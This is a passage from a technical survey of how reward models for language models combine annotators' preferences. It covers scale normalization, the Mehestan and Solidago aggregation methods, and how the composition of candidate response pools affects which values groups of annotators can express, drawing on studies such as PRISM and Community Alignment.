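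Finding the lowest reward requires comparing reward levels across groups, not just gaps between rewards. Neither of the paper's two algorithms gives the groups a common zero or unit. The running example shows how much the lack of a common scale can matter. If the annotators' scores are used as given, y3 has the highest minimum. The other rows add 10 to one annotator's scores, which changes none of the votes.

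| Scores | Minimum for y1 | Minimum for y2 | Minimum for y3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 4 | y3 |
| A's scores raised by 10 | 3 | 9 | 4 | y2 |
| B's scores raised by 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 | y1 |

Any of the three responses can win, depending on an arbitrary choice of zero. Either shift makes one annotator the worst off whatever the model writes, so that annotator has all the effective weight and gets their favorite response.

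Differences in scale can also distort the clusters. Suppose one cluster's reward model scores a 5 points higher than b, and another's scores b 1 point higher than a. A new annotator picks a 73 times out of 100. The first model predicts almost no votes for b, so each of the 27 greatly lowers the likelihood under that model. The log-likelihood of all the votes is −136 under the first cluster and −104 under the second, so the algorithm would put this annotator with the people who prefer b. Refitting the clusters or adding more might correct the mistake, but the extra clusters could separate people by consistency as much as by taste.

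The experiments give the method some support. With Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 simulating the annotators, all users were in the correct clusters after four rounds. In one dataset, the tuned model beat the base model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups, which reached 56% and 52%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the single model reached 55% and 45%. But GPT-4 simulated both groups, so they were probably about equally consistent. Testing the scale problem would require one group to choose much more erratically than the other.

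### Rewards built from shared components

Many newer designs build each annotator's reward from a few components that everyone shares:

r_i(y) = Σ_k w_ik·φ_k(y).

Each component φ_k scores a response on one aspect, such as brevity or formality, and w_ik is how much annotator i cares about that aspect. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling (LoRe), in which the developer learns the components and everyone's weights together by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. The components are then fixed, so a new annotator needs to make only a few comparisons. If the weights can take any value, doubling all of an annotator's weights doubles their rewards, so the overall size of the weights reflects how consistent that annotator is.

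Lee and colleagues instead require each annotator's weights to be positive and add up to 1. Annotators can still end up on different scales, and inconsistency can look like mixed taste. Suppose one component scores response a above response b by 4, and another scores b above a by 4. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, an annotator who chooses a over b 98% of the time gets all their weight on the first component. One who chooses a over b 73% of the time gets weights of 0.625 and 0.375, which put a above b by only 1. This second annotator might like both styles, or might want only the first and choose carelessly. Either way, when a developer adds the two annotators' rewards, the second counts a quarter as much as the first.

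Lee and colleagues' formula is less severe. It shrinks the predicted gap when an annotator's components disagree, so explaining the same votes takes a larger underlying gap. With the components in this example held fixed, if 73% of votes went to a, the weights would be 0.79 and 0.21 and the underlying gap would be 2.3. They introduced the formula to account for uncertainty, but it would also change how much hesitant annotators count if someone added up the rewards.

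Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, separate taste from consistency more explicitly. Their weights also add up to 1, but each annotator has a separate temperature that accounts for how erratic their choices are. Two annotators with the same priorities can have the same weights even if one is much less consistent. If a developer averaged these weights across annotators, hesitant and decisive people would count equally, at least with enough votes. Shen and colleagues instead use each user's weights to merge specialized models into a personal one.

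For each pair of responses, they rescale the differences between the component scores so that the largest is 1. This discards the overall size of the differences, so a pair of nearly identical responses counts as much as a pair of very different ones. They also standardize each component using its mean and standard deviation over a sample of outputs, so the unit of brevity or formality still depends on which outputs are in the sample.

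The pairs also limit what we can learn about an annotator from the votes. If the two responses in every pair are equally brief, the votes contain no direct evidence about how much the annotator values brevity. Before any votes, the model gives all components equal weight, so an annotator with few votes looks like someone who wants an even mixture. The method works well for its intended purpose on some tasks. After 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the personalized models beat an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories.

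Most published tests of these designs can't show whether the scale is right. Lee and colleagues, and Poddar and colleagues in their language experiments, measure how often the model gives a higher score to the response the user chose. Multiplying one user's rewards by ten wouldn't change that accuracy, but it would give that user ten times the weight in a sum of users' rewards.

### Setting the scale with reference completions

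A developer can also set the zero and the unit after fitting the individual reward models, by scoring the same reference completions with each model. The simplest version subtracts each annotator's average score on these completions, much as Ouyang and colleagues did for a single pooled reward model. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier done the same with reference summaries.

A common zero doesn't affect the ranking by total reward, but it does affect a rule that picks the response that is best for the worst-off annotator. Suppose the references are y1, y2 and y3 in equal numbers. The worst-off annotator is then 2.33 points below their average reward for the references under y1, 2.67 under y2 and 1.33 under y3, so y3 wins. Adding y4 to the references lowers A's average and makes y2 the winner, with A 0.75 points below average. This zero is less arbitrary than one that happens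 to come out of training, but whoever chooses the references influences which annotators count as badly off.

The unit can come from the same responses. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward so that responses from the starting model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Doing this separately for each annotator would be standard-deviation normalization over the starting model's responses. It would cancel β_i, because a more consistent annotator's larger reward gaps come with a proportionally larger spread. It would also cancel any real difference in how much annotators care about the prompt.

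InfAlign, a 2024 method by Ananth Balashankar and colleagues, includes a calibration step that replaces a reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Applying this step to each annotator's rewards separately would keep only their order. If annotators always choose the response they value more, a response's average quantile across annotators is again a Borda score, with the starting model's responses as the pool. If the pool is y1, y2 and y3, all three tie, but if y4 is added, y2 wins.

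Reference completions are useful because the developer can choose them separately from the comparison pairs. The developer can then pick the pairs that reveal the most about each annotator and still use the same fixed references to set everyone's scale. A fitted reward may still be wrong on references that differ from anything the annotator judged.

### Normalization during training

Some training algorithms rescale rewards automatically. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shen and colleagues used to train their specialized models, the language model generates a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

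If the developer adds the annotators' rewards first, GRPO divides the total by a single number, which doesn't change the annotators' relative weights. Those weights still reflect any differences in the annotators' consistency and amount of data. If the developer instead standardizes each annotator's reward before adding them, this is standard-deviation normalization with the sampled responses as the pool.

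With only two responses in a group, standardizing each annotator's rewards before combining them amounts to a majority vote, as does any other normalization. Larger groups preserve some information about the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. But an annotator who is almost indifferent between all the sampled responses still gets full influence, and much of that influence may come from errors in their reward model.

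Because the samples come from the model in training, the annotators' weights change as it learns, even though their individual reward functions stay the same. Suppose the model starts by writing y1, y2 and y3 equally often. Standardizing the rewards then makes A's weight 1.28 times B's, which is above the threshold of 1.2, so y1 has a higher combined score than y2. If training moves the model to writing y1 70% of the time, y2 20% and y3 10%, the ratio falls to 1.19 and y2 has the higher score.

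## Comparing annotators who judged different responses

Range and standard-deviation normalization put annotators on a common scale only if they have all judged the same responses. In practice, each annotator judges a small part of the data and often chooses that part. Allouah and colleagues give the example of peer review, where some reviewers prefer to review only the best papers and others prefer papers that are easy to reject, so the worst paper on one reviewer's list may be better than the best on another's.

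Suppose annotators C and D have the same utilities as A in the running example: 6 for y1, 1 for y2, 4 for y3 and −4 for y4. C judges y1, y2 and y3, while D judges y1, y2 and y4. Over the responses each one judged, C's utilities have a range of 5 and D's a range of 10. After range normalization, y1 beats y2 by one point for C and by half a point for D, so C has twice D's weight. Standard-deviation normalization gives almost the same ratio, 1.99.

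Missing judgments can reverse a ranking that all annotators agree on. If C judges only y1 and y3, range normalization gives y3 a score of 0 because it is the worse of the two. If D judges only y2 and y4, y2 gets a 1 because it is the better of the two. The combined scores then put y2 above y3, although C and D both prefer y3.

### Sparse unanimity

Allouah and colleagues propose a minimal test for rules that combine such scores. Suppose all voters agree on the true scores of a set of alternatives, but each voter scores only some of them, on a personal scale that multiplies the true scores by a positive number and adds a constant. Two voters are comparable if they both scored some pair of alternatives and each gave the two alternatives different scores. A rule is sparsely unanimous if it recovers the true scores, up to a choice of unit and zero, whenever every two voters are comparable and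 enough voters score each alternative. How many voters are enough may depend on the true scores, but not on who scored what.

Their example has four alternatives and two equal groups of voters. The last row of the table is an original calculation.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | none |
| Second group's scores | none | 0 | 4 | 6 |
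| Average after range normalization | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |

The first group subtracts 1 from every true score, and the second doubles the true scores and adds 2. All the voters are comparable because everyone distinguishes alternative 2 from alternative 3. Range normalization keeps the alternatives in the correct order, but it makes the middle gap four times as large as the outer ones when it should be twice as large.

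Worse failures are unavoidable for rules of this kind. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule cannot be sparsely unanimous if it normalizes each voter's scores without using anyone else's and then combines the scores for each alternative separately. The theorem requires some mild technical conditions, which range normalization, standard-deviation normalization, the mean and the median all meet.

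In the proof, alternative k has a true score of k, and every voter scores alternatives 1 and 2 and one other alternative. Range normalization gives alternative 1 a score of 0 and the voter's third alternative a score of 1, whether that is alternative 3 or 300, so every alternative from 3 upwards ties for first place. With 300 alternatives and equal numbers of voters for each third alternative, the correlation between the averaged scores and the true ones is 0.14, and it falls towards zero as the number of alternatives grows.

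The votes contain the missing information. A voter who scored alternative 3 puts alternative 2 halfway up the scale, while a voter who scored alternative 300 puts alternative 2 barely above alternative 1. Since everyone agrees about the gap between alternatives 1 and 2, we can stretch each voter's scale to make that gap equal, which places alternative 300 far above alternative 3. But this means adjusting one voter's scale based on another's.

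This problem arises when a developer fits a reward model for each annotator and normalizes each model separately. A pooled Bradley–Terry model doesn't have it when the annotators actually agree.

### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Allouah and colleagues' own rule, Mehestan, is sparsely unanimous. It starts with range normalization, then corrects each voter's scale by comparing voters two at a time. For voters n and m, it takes every pair of alternatives that both of them scored and distinguished, and divides m's gap by n's:

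s_nm = average over shared pairs of (size of m's gap ÷ size of n's gap).

This number is in effect m's vote on how far to stretch n's scale. The algorithm takes a robust average of all the votes on n's scale, which limits the effect of any one voter. A voter who can't be compared with anyone keeps the scale from the first step.

Next, the algorithm aligns the voters' zero points. For every voter m who scored any of the same alternatives as voter n, it takes the average difference between m's stretched scores and n's on those alternatives. It then adds a robust average of these differences to each of n's stretched scores. Finally, it computes each alternative's overall score as a robust median of the aligned scores.

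The following table applies the method to C and D from the first example, assuming there are as many voters similar to C as to D, and enough voters for the robust averages to equal ordinary ones.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C after range normalization | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | none |
| D after range normalization | 1 | 0.5 | none | 0 |
| C multiplied by 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | none |
| D multiplied by 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | none | 0 |
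| C after adding 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.825 | none |
| D after subtracting 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.375 | none | −0.375 |

C's gap between y1 and y2 is initially twice as large as D's. Voters like D therefore vote to halve C's scale, and voters like C vote to leave it alone, so C's scale is multiplied by the average, 0.75. By the same reasoning, D's scale is multiplied by 1.5. C and D now have the same gap between y1 and y2, and y1's leads over y3, y2 and y4 are in the correct proportions of 2 to 5 to 10.

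### What the shared responses decide when annotators disagree

Mehestan uses the size of each gap but not its direction. If one annotator's gaps on the shared responses are larger than another's, the method treats this as a difference in how they use the scale. That is correct when everyone agrees. When people want different things, the method only normalizes over the shared responses, which gives annotators roughly equal influence over those responses rather than equal weight per unit of utility.

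The shared responses then determine how each annotator's scores are scaled relative to the other's. If two annotators share a single pair, Mehestan makes the gap between the pair's scores the same for both. Suppose a developer does this for A and B from the running example, uses each person's reward model to score the remaining responses, and adds up the results. As before, y1 wins when A's weight is more than 1.2 times B's.

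| Shared pair | A's gap | B's gap | A's weight ÷ B's | Higher of y1 and y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 and y2 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 | tie |
| y1 and y3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | y2 |
| y2 and y3 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | y1 |

Averaging over many shared pairs would make the result less erratic. But if annotators choose what to judge, the result still wouldn't be neutral, because any two of them would share only the pairs that interested both.

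### Lipschitz resilience and its cost

Letting voters adjust each other's scales also gives dishonest voters a new way to attack. Allouah and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with voter n could try to shrink n's scale until n looks almost indifferent. They protect against this with Lipschitz resilience, which means that discarding any one voter's scores changes each result by at most a fixed amount, L. A group of F dishonest voters can therefore move a score by at most F times L. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median has this property, because a voter who is the only one to score an alternative can give it any score.

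The robust median in Mehestan is the value z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ_n |z − θ_n|,

where θ_n is voter n's score. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, however far away it is, and the first term pulls z towards zero. If N voters all give an alternative the same positive score θ, the result is either θ or N·L, whichever is smaller. The robust average works differently. It moves outlying votes closer to a robust median before averaging, and does so less as the number of voters grows, until it equals the ordinary average. Mehestan runs each of these operations with L/7 in place of L, so that their combined effect stays within L.

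The price of this protection is that many more people have to vote. An alternative with few votes stays near zero even if the voters are unanimous. The proof that Mehestan recovers unanimous scores requires this many voters for each alternative:

N₀ = (8/L)·(largest gap ÷ smallest nonzero gap)².

In the example with four alternatives, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so N₀ is 128/L. At L = 0.1, the setting in several of the experiments, that is 1,280 voters. That many voters are enough, but far fewer may be needed. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the trade-off. They also conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule could always recover a preference held by a majority, rather than all, of the active voters.

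### Simulations with biased sparsity

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 alternatives, with true scores drawn from a normal distribution. Each voter had a random scale and zero point, and scored each alternative with a fixed probability, called the density. To imitate voters who choose what to judge, they removed the scores that half the voters gave to the top 20% of alternatives and the scores that the other half gave to the bottom 20%. They ran each test 20 times and measured the correlation between the results and the true scores.

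Mehestan recovered the true scores once the density was high enough. Range normalization followed by a median did not, even at higher densities, and a median of the raw scores failed at every density. In a further test, each voter saw only the top or bottom part of the list (60% of the alternatives in the most extreme case) and scored a tenth of what they saw. Mehestan again did better than range normalization. It also did clearly better when a few alternatives had extreme true scores, because range normalization then squeezes all the others together.

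At the lowest densities, however, range normalization did better. The researchers suggest that too few voters were comparable, and a rough calculation supports this. Two voters must share at least two alternatives to be comparable. At a density of 10%, two voters from opposite halves share 1.8 alternatives on average and have a 54% chance of sharing at least two. At a density of 3%, that chance is about 1%.

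Setting L to 0.1 made the results only slightly worse when all voters were honest. With no limit on L, Mehestan did poorly once malicious voters joined. The results are encouraging for the problem of different scales, but every honest voter had the same preferences, so the simulations don't test whether the method sets fair weights for people who disagree.

### Solidago, a deployed system

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has scored Tournesol's videos since September 2023. It reports more than 190,000 comparisons by over 10,000 users, covering over 35,000 videos.

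Solidago fits a separate set of scores to each user's comparisons. Users answer on a slider from −10 to 10, so the model is a version of Bradley–Terry that accounts for the strength of each preference. A weak prior, equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 times each squared score, keeps the scores finite. Hoang and colleagues found that with a penalty ten times larger, videos needed many comparisons to reach a very high or low score. They worried that a penalty ten times smaller would let one comparison produce an extreme score.

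How people use the slider still has a large effect on their scale. If a user compares two videos once and moves the slider halfway to one end, the formula puts the videos 1.7 points apart. If the user moves it all the way, they are 10 points apart. Someone who usually moves the slider to the ends would start with a much larger scale than someone with the same opinions who stays nearer the middle. Making more comparisons also affects the scale, as in the previous section.

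Solidago puts users on a common scale with an adapted version of Mehestan that omits the initial range normalization, on the grounds that comparisons already provide a reasonable unit. Most users have made far too few comparisons for Mehestan's guarantees to apply. The average user has made about 19, which involve at most 38 videos. Two users who each picked 38 of the 35,000 videos at random would share 0.04 videos on average, although real users overlap more because some videos are popular.

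Solidago therefore calibrates the scale on up to 100 of the most active users who meet a minimum level of trust, then fits everyone else's scale to theirs. It uses a pair of videos to compare two users' scales only if each user's scores for the two videos differ by at least twice the estimated uncertainties. The calibrating users' scores determine how much a point of anyone else's score counts, but not which videos other users prefer. Hoang and colleagues suspect that Tournesol's contributors as a whole are far from representative.

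Self-selection causes another problem, because users mostly rate good videos. A video that nobody has rated gets a default score of zero, so without a correction it would look as good as an average rated one. Solidago shifts the scores so that about 15% of rated videos fall below zero, assuming that this share is worse than a random YouTube video. The comparisons contain no evidence about the right percentage, because people rarely compare random videos.

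A simulation with 30 users and 100 videos varied how strongly users preferred to rate videos they liked. The stronger this preference, the less Solidago's scores correlated with the true ones. The correlation fell most when the scaling step had a small L, which left users' scales almost unadjusted. There is therefore a trade-off between security against manipulation and correction for self-selection.

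The last step combines users' scores for each video, with L set to 0.1. Two contributors can raise a video's displayed score to at most 19.6, and Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20, so a video needs at least three contributors to be recommended. Solidago also aims for roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median, which favors videos that nearly everyone likes. When the researchers varied this percentile, the videos that fell furthest in rank among 484 heavily rated ones were political or dealt with polarizing topics such as eating meat.

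Solidago shows that a common scale is workable with thousands of volunteers. It is harder to say whether it is the right scale, since there are no true scores to check against. Hoang and colleagues didn't collect feedback systematically, though they report that several active users noticed an improvement.

### When annotators share no responses

Preference data for language models are usually much sparser than Tournesol's. A typical response appears in one comparison, and many annotators write their own prompts, as in PRISM. If no two annotators have judged the same responses, Mehestan cannot compare their scales, so it leaves them as they were after range normalization, the method that the impossibility theorem rules out.

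Some datasets avoid the problem of comparing annotators who judged different responses by having people judge the same small pools. *TasteRoute* (2026), which studies how to choose a video-generation model for each user, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each set of videos in a pool that are linked by a chain of comparisons. Scores from different sets have no common zero, because no comparison connects the sets. Without shared pools, a developer needs another basis for comparing annotators.

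Shared features are the obvious candidate for comparing annotators who judged different responses, and many of the pluralistic models in the previous section already use them. A developer could choose fixed reference responses, predict each annotator's scores for them, and apply Mehestan to the predictions. The win-rate scores of Poddar and colleagues already work similarly, because they use the same fixed set of opponents for every user.

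*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of such features and works out when annotators' choices are enough to learn them. The users must be diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change someone's best response. For example, if nobody in the data cares about warmth, a learner can't tell from their choices what a warm response looks like. When the users are diverse enough, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded over time, but otherwise the loss keeps growing for a broad class of learners.

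This result is about giving each user their own best response, which does not require comparing rewards between users. The model also assumes that all users follow the same choice formula, with no separate parameter for how consistent each one is. Kang adds that the evidence for personalized models is mixed, since some studies find that they beat pooled models and another finds that pooled models often do at least as well.

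Even with good features, predictions can bring back the problem this section began with. Suppose two annotators both value brevity and warmth at one point per unit. The first has judged pairs that differ in both features, but the second has judged only pairs that differ in brevity, so the penalty on large weights leaves the second annotator's estimated weight on warmth at zero. If the developer then uses a reference pair in which one response is briefer by 1 unit and warmer by 3, the predicted gap is 4 for the first annotator and 1 for the second. Making these gaps equal would give the second annotator four times as much weight on brevity as the first, although their preferences are identical.

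Solidago's rule about uncertainty would help here. The model's estimate of how the second annotator feels about warmth should be very uncertain, so the reference pair would not qualify and the developer would need one that differs mainly in brevity. This requires accurate estimates of uncertainty for each annotator, which are hard to get from a few choices. Hoang and colleagues list as an open problem how to predict users' scores for videos those users haven't compared. For security reasons, Solidago lets users influence only the scores of videos they have compared.

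Clusters of similar responses are a cruder substitute. If a developer treats all brief refusals as one item and all detailed answers as another, most annotators will have judged some of the same items. But responses within a cluster differ in quality. Suppose the average gap between two clusters is 3 points for everyone, but a single response can be up to 1 point better or worse than its cluster's average. Two annotators who each judged one response from each cluster could then have true gaps between 1 and 5 points, so matching those gaps could make one annotator count five times as much as the other. Judging more responses would average out random differences but not systematic ones, such as when experts ask harder questions and so see detailed answers that are worse than those other people see.

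A developer could also ask annotators to judge single responses against fixed thresholds. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward for each response as having a mean and a standard deviation. It proves that comparisons alone can't determine either, but that adding judgements against two such thresholds determines both. If the thresholds were "acceptable" and "excellent", the distance between them would supply the unit, and annotators would not need to share any responses. But they would need to mean the same thing by both words, which is hard to check unless they have judged some of the same responses.

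## Whether real candidate pools favour some groups

Researchers have good evidence that language models' default responses leave out values that many people hold, but much less evidence about how this omission affects the relative weight of different groups of annotators.

### What people prefer and what models write

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They put together 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and showed each participant 20. Every prompt came with four responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One was the model's default answer. The model wrote the other three to express different values, and the researchers chose them so that two stood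 at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced.

Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

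The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's choices. In every country, the averages centered on the middle of both dimensions and spread widely in all directions. The distributions looked similar across countries, so most of the differences were between people in the same country.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to label the values expressed in the answers. On the responses shown to participants, its labels matched the researchers' 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

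The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. It excludes every choice of the default Llama response, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. By a rough calculation, a typical American therefore had about three scored choices on each dimension. With so few, someone who picked among the three labeled responses at random would have a 37% chance of scoring below the midpoint on a given dimension, so part of the spread between people is due to chance. The models' averages covered all the prompts, so chance affected them much less.

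When the researchers included the default choices, people's averages moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. The evidence that models underrepresent traditional values is therefore stronger than the evidence about survival values. The study tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newer models that have replaced them may behave differently.

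For preference data, the more important figure is how often a set of four responses contains at least one of a given kind. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because the wording can become more random without the values becoming more varied.

### Why a group needs responses that differ

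Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the annotators' choices can't show who prefers which.

Pooled reward models share this problem with pluralistic ones when a feature never differs within a pair. Suppose half the annotators care only about religious content, while the other half care only about brevity and choose the shorter of two replies 73% of the time. If every reply is secular, the first half choose at random. The shorter reply then gets about 62% of all the votes, and a pooled reward model scores it 0.47 higher than the longer one. With only the second half's votes, the difference would be 1. The annotators who care about religious content supply half the comparisons, but their votes only make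 the preference for brevity look weaker. If the tuned model later writes a religious reply, the votes provide no information about that feature, so its effect on the score depends on how the neural network generalizes.

Replies that differ only slightly in a feature give almost as little information about its weight as replies that don't differ in it at all. The information from each comparison grows roughly with the square of the difference, so if the replies differ a tenth as much in religious content, it takes about 100 times as many comparisons to estimate the weight equally well.

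If a whole kind of response is missing from the pool, reweighting the existing comparisons can't fix the problem.

### Sampling responses with different values

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to be included. They do this by giving one model a single instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," which doesn't name any particular values. On the survey prompts, this raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

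If each of those sets contains exactly one traditional response, three of the six possible pairs in each set compare it with a non-traditional one. The share of all pairs that make this comparison would then rise from 7.5% to 30%.

The researchers tested whether this helps models learn people's values. They built three candidate pools for about 6,000 opening prompts from the PRISM dataset. One had ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the last had negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then played an annotator with one type of value, such as traditional values, and chose the response in each set that best expressed it. The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare them with the original models.

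The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after imitation training on the chosen responses, followed by DPO. Each figure is the percentage of the time that the tuned model's response expressed the value better than the original model's, and 50% means no change.

| Value | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
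| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The simulated annotator supplied every vote, so its nominal weight was 100%. It always favored traditional values, but with ordinary samples the tuned model became no more traditional than before. The responses in a set were often tied on the value being judged, which made the annotator's choice arbitrary.

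The researchers tried four learning methods, two model sizes and four values. Negatively correlated samples did better than PRISM's responses in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was putting ten chosen responses in the smaller model's prompt to teach it survival values. The gains varied a lot. With GRPO, the larger model went only from 50% to 55% on secular-rational values. The GRPO results are harder to compare because the researchers usually penalised the model more for moving away from the starting model when they trained it on PRISM's responses, to stop it from collapsing into refusals.

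This is strong evidence that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn from votes. Errors by the judge don't weaken this evidence much, since the same judge labeled the data and scored the results. But the test used one simulated annotator at a time, so the models didn't have to weigh disagreeing groups against each other. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they showed the benefit only for these two dimensions.

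### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. They collected it in two waves in 2025. About two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English, and the median annotator made 67 choices over 26 conversations.

Each conversation began with a prompt that the researchers had prepared. In this first turn, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response, all from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In later turns, they wrote their own prompts and chose among four negatively correlated responses. They explained their reasons for 44% of the choices.

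At least ten people judged the same set of responses for 2,582 of the prompts, which allows a direct comparison of their preferences. But the researchers excluded politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects when generating the prepared prompts, so there is the least overlap on subjects where people may disagree most.

The annotators aren't fully representative either. All of them needed some English, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's target mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but not of education or politics.

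Negatively correlated sampling doesn't make a candidate pool neutral. The instruction doesn't set how often each kind of value should appear, so a value's frequency in the pool need not match the share of people who hold it. A pooled model's ranking still depends on those frequencies.

### What PRISM found

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each person to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, received responses from up to four models and rated each response from 1 to 100. In every later turn, they received two responses, both from the model they had rated highest.

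Each participant therefore influenced their own candidate pool by writing the prompt and choosing the model. The later responses were more alike than the opening ones, and people's ratings of them differed less.

Different groups raised different topics. The researchers sorted most of the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics people chose. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But the overlap was large. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the writers were at least as demographically varied as a random sample. For instance, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God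 exists.

The ranking of the models changed with the topic and the participants. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Rankings based on 100 random people were very noisy, so some of the regional differences may be chance. Since people in different regions also wrote different prompts, these results can't separate the effect of the participants' preferences from that of their prompts.

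The researchers also simulated choosing one model for everyone from the ratings of a small sample of people. Choosing with 100 American men tended to give a worse result for the US population than choosing with a representative sample of 100 Americans. Choosing with 100 white Americans seemed to give a slightly better result for the whole population but a worse one for people who weren't white. The most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside others. These simulations keep the set of models fixed and change who votes, which is a matter of nominal weight.

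### How large the effect could be

If two groups would vote alike on every pair, changing the candidate pool can't favour either of them. Several recent results suggest that differences between people, or at least between demographic groups, are modest.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed the opening responses in PRISM. They found that people differ consistently in how much they value features such as length. But adding personal information to a model improved its predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

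*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to models trained on PRISM's ratings. Participants preferred these models to both a generic model and one whose prompt described the participant. But a model that adapted to each person's earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings together.

But both studies depend on PRISM's candidate pool, so they can't rule out a large effect. If the responses rarely differed on religion or tradition, the ratings would contain little evidence of how people differ on those subjects, and personalization would help little even if people differ a lot. Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that each person had too few conversations. The small gains could come from either of these problems, or from people wanting much the same thing.

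*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models should behave in everyday situations, avoids the first problem because its options were designed to differ. Ten people judged each scenario, choosing between an action that displayed a trait and one that didn't. Demographic groups chose the action that displayed the trait at similar overall rates. This is better evidence that demographic differences are small, although two groups can have the same overall rate and still disagree about particular scenarios.

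People disagree much more often than these group averages suggest. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, and found real disagreement, as opposed to ties and slight preferences, in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a sample of these cases that they read, the most common cause was response length, and formatting was also common. Reward models still scored one response above the other by about as much as when annotators agreed.

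The weight of people who like short answers depends on the candidate pool, even though they may not share an age, nationality or political party. A survey that compares only demographic averages would miss this group. The same is true of the people in the Community Alignment survey who preferred traditional responses, since they lived in all five countries.

There is also some evidence that the same groups tend to be disadvantaged across models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared how closely the answers that reward models score highly on opinion questions match those of different demographic groups. The ranking of groups was similar across reward models. Similar candidate pools could cause this, but so could similar annotators or the underlying models' training text.

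The simulated Paris study and the Pew survey questions described earlier show only that such effects are possible. Ordinary candidate pools probably make little difference to the balance between demographic groups on everyday prompts, but they probably matter a lot for people whose values the default responses rarely express, on prompts where those values are relevant.

### The missing experiment

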